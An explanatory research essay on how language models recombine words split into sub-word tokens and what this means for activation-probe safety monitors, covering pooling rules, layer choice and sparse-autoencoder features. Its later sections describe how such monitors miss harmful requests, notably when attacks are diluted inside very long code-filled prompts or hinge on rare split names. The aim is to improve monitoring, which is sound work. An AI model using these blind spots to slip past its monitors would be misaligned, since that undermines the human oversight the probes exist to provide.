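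Patching gives low layer numbers because it has the weakest requirement for success. A patch at Layer 2 succeeds if the vector holds enough information for the remaining layers to complete the word, so patching shows when the fragments' information has arrived, though the word may still be far from finished. The nearest-embedding method allows no further processing and requires the vector to be in the format of the model's input, which a middle layer may not use.

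Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that the embedding of "poor" is (1, 0) and that of "error" is (0, 1). An imaginary model identifies "poor" by layer 5 but stores every word rotated by a quarter turn, so its vector for "poor" is (0, 1). The nearest embedding is "error", so the first method fails to detect the word. Patching the same vector works perfectly because the later layers use rotated vectors. If the model rotates them back at layer 15, the first method dates recognition ten layers later than patching does, although the model holds the same information about the word at both layers. Kaplan and colleagues had to learn a rotation of this kind before they could reuse middle-layer vectors as input embeddings.

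The repetition test falls between these two. It allows some further processing, but it needs a vector that can stand in for an ordinary token.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the layer to report. Layer 2 is the first layer at which patching closes 80% of the gap, while the other numbers are the layers where each method works best, and a curve always passes a threshold at or before its peak. Word length also matters. Kaplan and colleagues tested many words of more than two fragments, and for those, patching also points to Layers 5 and 6. The patching and repetition estimates may therefore differ little for comparable words, but the nearest-embedding estimate would probably remain much later.

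Showing that information has reached the last fragment requires activation patching, and showing that the vector can stand in for the word requires something like the repetition test. Brain recordings are even harder to interpret. Like a successful probe, an effect of transition probability at 170 ms shows that activity varies with a property of the word, but it doesn't show that later steps use that information.

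### Where the analogy breaks down

A reader starts by taking the word apart, while the network starts by putting it together. Detokenization therefore corresponds most closely to recombination, which comes near the end of the sequence in Fruchter and Marantz's experiment, and not to the M170. The two orders agree better if we count tokenization as part of the model's sequence. The tokenizer splits the word, the embedding matrix supplies a vector for each fragment, and the early layers combine the vectors, much as readers in a decomposition theory split a word, look up its parts and recombine them. But a reader who looks up "clean" finds a meaning, while the embedding of "h" in un|h|appiness gives the model almost nothing to recombine.

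Readers also see most of a short word at one glance, so the "-er" can affect how they process "corn" from the beginning. In a left-to-right model, reinterpretation has to happen entirely at the last fragment. The vector at "corn" stays the same, and later tokens can still attend to it.

A transformer's layers do not correspond directly to milliseconds of brain activity. The layers run in a fixed order, each contributing once per token, and within one pass the output of a deep layer never returns to a shallower one. The brain has connections in both directions, so a region can contribute at several points in time. Whiting and colleagues found that between 400 and 470 ms, "corner" produced more activity than "farmer" in the left fusiform gyrus, the region usually associated with the early analysis of letters. They suggest that this was feedback from later stages.

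A model also has no response time, because every token passes through the same layers. Researchers can instead use surprisal, or the first layer at which some method can decode the word, but each relies on its own assumptions. The depth estimates above show how much that layer depends on the method.

### Priming a language model

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, adapted priming by using surprisal in place of response time. They gave BERT a sentence with a missing word, such as "I want to become a ___", and put a single word in front of it. The target was "pilot", the related prime was "airplane" and the unrelated prime was "table". For target $T$ and sentence $C$, the priming effect is

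$$F = \mathrm{Surp}(T \mid \text{unrelated}, C) - \mathrm{Surp}(T \mid \text{related}, C)$$

If the probability of "pilot" were 1/32 after "table" and 1/8 after "airplane", the surprisals would be 5 and 3 bits, and the effect would be the difference, 2 bits. A positive effect corresponds to a faster response in people.

One study tested BERT on 2,112 sets of target and prime words from a large database of human priming, placing each set in eleven contexts that ranged from a neutral one to sentences that almost determined the missing word. BERT showed clear priming when the context left many options open for the missing word. The effect shrank as the sentence became more informative, and in the most informative sentences a related prime often made the target less likely. A model that shows no priming in one sentence may therefore show it in another, so experimenters have to control the context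 as carefully as the words.

This method suits "airplane" and "pilot" better than "corner" and "corn". BERT has to guess a missing word, whereas a participant in a lexical decision task recognises a word on the screen. An experimenter also cannot mask a prime from a model, because the prime stays in the context and every later layer can attend to it. The procedure therefore resembles experiments with visible primes, in which "corner" primes "corn" weakly or not at all. Examining the model's vectors for the prime itself, without a target, is a better way to study the early stage.

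### A test with three kinds of pair

Such a test could reuse the pairs from the human experiments: transparent ("walker", "walk"), opaque ("corner", "corn") and form-control ("brothel", "broth"). For each layer $l$, the researcher would measure how much more the prime's vector resembles the stem than an unrelated word's vector does:

$$G^{l} = \cos(h^{l}_{\text{prime}}, h^{l}_{\text{stem}}) - \cos(h^{l}_{\text{unrelated}}, h^{l}_{\text{stem}})$$

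Each vector $h^l$ comes from the last token of a word presented alone. The unrelated word should have the same ending and number of tokens as the prime, so "hunter" could be paired with "corner" and "satchel" with "brothel". Otherwise the score might reflect the prime's ending, such as the "er" in "corner".

How a word is divided in the input matters more for the model than for human participants. The model has nothing to split if "corner" is a single token, and if the input is corn|er, the experimenter has already separated the stem. Single characters are the fairest choice, because the model then has to find "corn" among the letters as a reader does. Gemma 2 9B would be a good subject, since it loses little accuracy when text is split into characters. The researcher should still read the model's activations only at the last character, because at the "n" of "corner" the model has received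 the same text as for "corn".

The theories describe human readers and don't cover model layers, so any prediction about layers requires assuming that early layers correspond to early processing in readers. Under that assumption, the theories predict roughly the following.

| Theory | Early layers | Middle layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early split by spelling | Transparent and opaque equally high, form control lower | Transparent stays high, opaque falls |
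| Embedded word found first | All three about equally high | Form control falls below the other two |
| Whole word found first | Only the effect of shared letters | Transparent rises |
| Race between two routes | Suffixed primes high, especially rare ones | Transparent high, more so for rare primes |
| Networks without stored morphemes | Only the effect of shared letters | Score rises with similarity of meaning |

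The early layers would be the most informative, because the vectors reflect meaning by the middle layers. Transparent pairs such as "walker" and "walk" are almost guaranteed to score high there, however the model computed their meanings. Comparing "corner" with "brothel" avoids this problem, since neither is related in meaning to its stem. If "corner" reliably scored higher than "brothel" in the early layers, that would mean the model treats "er" as a suffix even where it isn't one.

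The test separates the third and fifth theories poorly, because both predict little effect at first and an advantage for transparent pairs later. It would separate them better with added pairs like "barely" and "bare", which share a stem, and "attach" and "glue", which are about as similar in meaning but share nothing else. If similarity of form and meaning explains everything, "barely" should gain no more than the sum of what its letters and its meaning contribute separately.

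An early trace of "corn" in "corner" could still be a by-product that the model never uses. The researcher could check by subtracting the direction of "corn" from the early vectors and seeing whether this changes the late-layer vector for "corner" more than subtracting the direction of an unrelated stem does. None of the model experiments described so far compares all three kinds of pair, though other researchers may have done so.

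## Which token and layer a safety monitor should read

A trace of "bomb" left in a model's vector for "bombastic" could set off a false alarm in a safety monitor, although a trace of "corn" in "corner" would do little harm. Many of these monitors are probes, which use vectors the model already computes and so need little extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs under a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. The developer still has to choose which layers to use and how to combine the scores from different tokens, and both choices are harder when words are split into several tokens.

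### From token scores to one decision

A linear monitor computes a score at each token $j$ from the vector $h_j$ in the chosen layer:

$$s_j = w \cdot h_j + b$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$, as for any linear probe. To reach one decision about a whole text, the monitor has to pool the token scores. Most pooling rules are weighted averages:

$$S = \sum_j a_j s_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

The mean gives every token the same weight. A softmax rule makes the weights proportional to $e^{s_j/\varphi}$, which favours tokens with high scores, especially if $\varphi$ is small. An attention rule learns a second vector $q$ and makes the weights proportional to $e^{q \cdot h_j}$, so a token's weight doesn't have to depend on its score. The maximum puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token.

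Suppose a monitor looks for signs of distress, and a text contains un|h|appiness. The positions of "un" and "h" don't yet have access to the whole word, so they score −2, like every other token in the text. Only "appiness" scores 6. If the last fragment has weight $a$, the pooled score is

$$S = 6a - 2(1 - a) = 8a - 2$$

With an alarm threshold of zero, the monitor detects the word only if $a$ is above 1/4. The mean gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, so it detects the word alone but misses it in any text of four or more tokens. The table compares several rules, using $\varphi = 5$ for softmax and, for attention, a $q \cdot h_j$ that is 5 higher at the last fragment than elsewhere. The window rules pool each run of ten neighbouring tokens separately, or the whole text if it is shorter, and keep the highest result.

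| Pooling rule | 3 tokens | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.67 | −1.60 | −1.99 |
| Softmax | 3.70 | −0.35 | −1.96 |
| Attention | 5.89 | 5.09 | −0.97 |
| Mean in the best window | 0.67 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Attention in the best window | 5.89 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Attention gives the last fragment about 148 times the weight of any other token, but this is no longer enough once the text exceeds 446 tokens. A window stops the dilution from growing with text length. Taking the maximum score avoids dilution altogether, but lets a single wrong score trigger an alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, the monitor would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token texts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token texts.

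The example is a harder case than most real text, because tokens after "unhappiness" can attend to it and pick up part of the concept, which would raise their scores too.

### What happens in long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes read vectors from one layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. To save computation, they trained most of the probes without long prompts, then tested them on very long ones made by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

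| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention in the best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

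Attention pooling alone didn't prevent dilution, although it worked about as well as the other rules on short prompts. Part of the failure may come from the threshold, which the researchers set using short prompts. Since the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, a lower threshold for long texts might have caught some of the attacks. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3% of the long attacks, and it flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

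These tests diluted a complete request, which normally contains many relevant tokens. A single word whose meaning appears only at its last fragment would be easier to miss. But few harmful requests depend on one word. The most likely exceptions are requests that would be harmless without the name of a particular chemical, drug or piece of malware, and tokenizers often split such names because they are rare.

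### When the whole conversation matters

Averaging worked much better for McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their monitor uses layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained it on invented conversations and tested it on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling gave the best results, with little difference between them.

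The researchers suggest these rules did well because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Their texts also had at most about 4,000 tokens. On one set of medical dialogues, taking the maximum did nearly as well as the best rules, possibly because specific words determined the stakes. The right pooling rule therefore depends on whether the concept is spread over a text or concentrated in a few words.

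Reading only the last token of the whole conversation gave consistently poor results. That token could be a full stop hundreds of tokens after the important word, so the result is weak evidence about how well reading the last fragment of each word would work.

A monitor can also learn weights that downplay the word that matters. In one example, the word "jammer" got a high concept score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. That label may be correct if the text is a real research question, but the example still shows that a high score at the right token doesn't guarantee detection.

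The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language model classifier detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a model that needs more compute.

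### Pooling over a name or date

A monitor can also pool token scores over a short phrase instead of a whole text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to detect names, dates and citations that a model makes up (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). The probe converts each token's score into a probability, and the highest probability within a name or date becomes the score for the whole phrase.

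Training has to allow for the fact that the error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", for example, "born", "in" and "20" could all be right and only "02" wrong. If every token in the phrase had the label "wrong", the probe would learn to give high scores to harmless tokens. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two measures of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\!\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

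BCE is a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The first sum covers individual tokens, with label $y_i$ and a weight $c_i$ that is ten times higher inside a name or date. The second covers each phrase $s$ as a whole and requires only one token in a wrong phrase to score high. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one.

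On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The probe caught 65% of wrong items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of correct ones. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's layers raised the AUROC to 0.90 and the share of wrong items caught to 72%, but such adapters can change what the model writes.

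Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. A language model with web search produced the labels. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The date example closely resembles a split word. The vector at "20" can't reflect "02", because that token comes later. Taking the maximum lets the probe use the last token without a rule for selecting it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also pools over phrases, but replaces the linear probe with a small neural network to capture patterns a linear one would miss.

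### At or after the last fragment

Knowing where words end can still help a monitor that takes the maximum score over all tokens. The maximum includes the last fragment, but if an earlier fragment causes a false alarm, a low score on the last fragment won't cancel it.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "bombastic" into bomb|astic, and a probe for explosives scores "bomb" at 5 and "astic" at −3. The high score at "bomb" is reasonable, because the model has received the same text as it would for the word "bomb". The next token shows that the word is "bombastic", but the vector at "bomb" doesn't change, so the maximum over the tokens is still 5. A monitor that used only the last fragment of each word would get −3 and raise no alarm. It could still take the maximum over different words, which would avoid the dilution in the earlier example.

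Waiting for a complete word causes a short delay in some systems. Llama 2's tokenizer marks the beginnings of words, so a monitor can't determine that "bomb" is complete until the next token arrives. This doesn't matter for a finished prompt, but when the monitor checks text as the model writes it, the developer has to accept either a one-token delay or some false alarms. For a very dangerous concept, the false alarms may be preferable.

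A monitor that reads late layers might do better if it also includes the tokens after the word. In the drug-name experiments by Mo and colleagues, the affix's effect moved from the end of the name to the end of the prompt in later layers. But patching only shows which vectors affect the answer, and a probe may detect the concept more easily in other vectors, so a developer would have to test separately whether the later tokens help.

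### Choosing the layer

Recent monitors read layers at very different depths. The Gemini probes use a middle layer, the high-stakes probe uses a layer 39% of the way through the model, and the hallucination probe uses one at about 95%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines all layers and reports that performance falls with fewer layers.

These choices can differ because the monitors detect different things. A dangerous topic may be detectable soon after the model has assembled the relevant words, while whether a date is false depends on facts that the model may retrieve later. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly, so a nearby layer would probably have worked almost as well.

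For split words, the main danger is reading at too early a layer. In Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, a probe at the middle layer would be late enough in eleven of the twelve models, even for four-fragment words. The exception is BLOOM-7B1, which reached the 80% mark for these words at Layer 17 of 30. A monitor at Layer 15 might work well for whole words, but it would read four-fragment words while the model was still combining the fragments.

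More extreme splits could cause problems in other models. When Llama 3.2 3B received text one character at a time, most words became recoverable only in the middle and late layers. Estimates of assembly depth for a single model also vary with the method, so a developer can't simply copy a layer number from a paper. The safest procedure is to measure the monitor's accuracy at each layer.

Ordinary cross-validation may not be enough for choosing a layer, because most words in English text are single tokens. If 5% of the examples in a test set depend on a split word, and detection of those examples rises from 40% to 80% at a deeper layer, overall detection rises by only two percentage points. A three-point loss on the other examples would outweigh that gain and make the earlier layer look better. Developers should therefore report accuracy on split words separately.

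A probe that reads every layer avoids the need to choose one and still takes little compute. But it has more weights to learn and may pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The results of *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggest that the extra information is worth this risk, at least for the questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the paper tested.

### Predicting whether a word has come together

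A monitor could also check whether the model has assembled a word before relying on the word's vector. Busigin and Pinter built a simple predictor for this. They ranked artificially split words by canonicity, took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and averaged the vectors at the last fragment in each group. The predictor is the direction from one average to the other:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} \rVert}$$

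The score of a new word is the dot product of its vector with $\hat d$. For example, if the success average were (4, 3) and the failure average (1, −1), their difference would be (3, 4) and $\hat d$ would be (0.6, 0.8). The success average would then score 4.8 and the failure average −0.2. A new vector of (2, 1) would score 2.0, slightly closer to the failure average.

They applied this at Layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, where patching had closed 80% of the gap for two-fragment words. With a separate direction for each setting, the AUROC was 0.94 for words presented alone and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. The direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to chance. All splits of a given word were kept in the same set, either training or test, so the predictor can't have succeeded just by memorizing particular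 words.

Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. The direction learned from isolated words transferred well to sentences at the layer chosen for each model, but it became less reliable in deeper layers, as the last fragment picked up more context. In Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, the direction's AUROC fell below 0.7 in those deeper layers, which is good evidence for choosing the layer separately for each model.

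The high scores are partly due to an easy test. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. Every test word also exists as a single token, so the splits were artificial even in natural sentences.

It is therefore unclear how well the predictor works on the words a monitor most needs it for, such as rare chemical names that the tokenizer always splits. A low score on such a name could mean that the model failed to assemble the name from its fragments, or only that the name is unfamiliar.

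Even an imperfect predictor could help decide which texts need a closer look. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to screen prompts, then passed the roughly 8% with scores in the middle range to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. A developer could also select prompts in which an important word had a low assembly score, and test whether this catches attacks that selecting by probe score misses.

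### Single neurons and sparse autoencoders

A developer might instead look for one neuron that responds to a dangerous word, but this is risky in early layers, where one neuron often responds to many unrelated phrases. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these overlapping signals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active features. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, with a standard second step that rebuilds the vector, it computes

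$$f = g\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the original vector, $f$ lists the strength of each feature, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $\hat x$ is the rebuilt vector. There are many more features than numbers in $x$, but training forces nearly all of them to be zero for any given $x$. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If one feature seemed to represent explosives, a monitor could use it instead of a newly trained probe.

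One weakness is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes using features for a word's first letter. Suppose the vector for "short" is $u + v$, where $u$ represents "starts with S" and $v$ represents the particular word. An autoencoder could use one feature for each part, but it can rebuild the vector equally well with a single feature for $u + v$, and training favors having fewer active features. The "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short", although it works for most other words.

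In a monitor, this could produce gaps that are hard to notice. A general feature for toxic substances might respond to dozens of them but stay off for one that has its own feature. The gap comes from how the autoencoder divides up the model's vector, which still contains the information. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product of $u + v$ with $u$ is still 1, so a linear probe for $u$ would detect it.

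*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether autoencoder features make better probes. Arora and colleagues cite it as evidence that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often do better. McKenzie and colleagues chose ordinary probes because of doubts about the reliability of autoencoders for monitoring. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

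A feature can have a clear label without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that had activated the feature. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. These scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

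The likely reason is that even a random network converts the same token into similar vectors each time, so a feature can have a simple and accurate explanation such as "the token 'er'". Features in random models usually stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas deeper features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens.

A safety monitor that reads an early-layer feature may detect only a fragment of a word, even if the feature is well labelled. If a feature labelled "explosives" responds to the token "bomb", the developer should check whether it also responds to other words for explosives and whether it stays off at the end of bomb|astic, because a good label score doesn't establish either.

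These problems don't make individual neurons a better choice. Arora and colleagues linked roughly 200 neurons to subject-verb agreement, and together these explained the model's behaviour about as compactly as autoencoder features did. This result supports using neurons in groups, but it provides little evidence of how well any one of them would work as a monitor.

### When the concept is active but the word is unknown

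Even a correct reading of the last fragment may not show that the model knows the word. The ending of an invented name such as "dimicillin" can be enough to activate information about antibiotics. Whether this is a problem depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor that detects medical conversations should probably flag a question about dimicillin, because the user is asking for medical advice, but one that detects made-up facts should not treat an active antibiotic concept as evidence that the drug exists.

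A model may represent familiarity separately from the topic. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for whether a model knows a person or thing, and showed that these directions influence whether it answers or declines. A monitor could therefore use one probe for topic and another for familiarity. If a name scored high for topic but low for familiarity, the system could look it up before answering.

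It isn't clear that the hallucination probe already does this. The researchers trained it to detect false names and dates, but it also reached an AUROC of 0.86 on mathematical answers from Llama 3.3 70B, so it may have learned a general sign that the model is unsure or mistaken. If so, it could miss invented drugs that the model describes confidently. Obeso and colleagues also point out that many false statements combine real names in the wrong way, so knowing every name in a sentence doesn't show that the sentence is true.

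Researchers could test this directly by asking models about invented drugs, some with real endings ("dimicillin") and some with complete nonsense names ("dimiglimto"). They would then run the hallucination probe on the answers that treat the drug as real, all of which are false. If the probe gave lower scores to the answers about "dimicillin", the familiar ending would have caused errors in the monitor as well as the model.

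### Whether split words reduce a monitor's accuracy

There is a reasonable case that current monitors already handle most of this. In most of the models tested, fragments have combined well before the middle layers. Later tokens can also pick up the word's meaning, and a probe with learned weights can find the useful positions without being given word boundaries. Most harmful requests contain several relevant words, so one badly assembled word may not matter. The case is strongest for short English prompts about common topics. It is weaker for long prompts, where attention pooling missed most attacks until the researchers added long examples to the training data. It is also weaker for languages such as Odia that need many more tokens than English, because a probe trained mainly on English would have had few training examples of words split into so many pieces.

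The main results of the monitor studies don't settle the question because they don't separate whole words from split ones. Kramár and colleagues compare accuracy across types and lengths of prompt, McKenzie and colleagues across datasets, and Obeso and colleagues across datasets and kinds of name. Busigin and Pinter come closest, but they predict whether a model has assembled a word from its fragments, not whether a monitor detects harm. Other researchers may have directly measured how splitting words affects monitors.

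A fair test of how splitting affects the monitor would use the same word in the same sentence, once as a single token and once in pieces, with the alarm threshold fixed in advance. Comparing whole words with different, naturally split words would be misleading, because the split words are rarer and the model may know less about them. Splitting a word also adds tokens, which lowers the word's share of a mean over tokens even if the model assembles it perfectly. Adding the same number of neutral tokens to the unsplit version could correct for this.

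If detection fell only for splits with low canonicity, failed assembly would be the likely cause, and reading a deeper layer or using the assembly predictor might help. If it fell equally for all splits, the pooling rule or the training data would be a more likely cause. Names that the tokenizer normally splits would need a separate test, perhaps with two models with similar abilities but different vocabularies, so that a name is one token in the first and several in the second.
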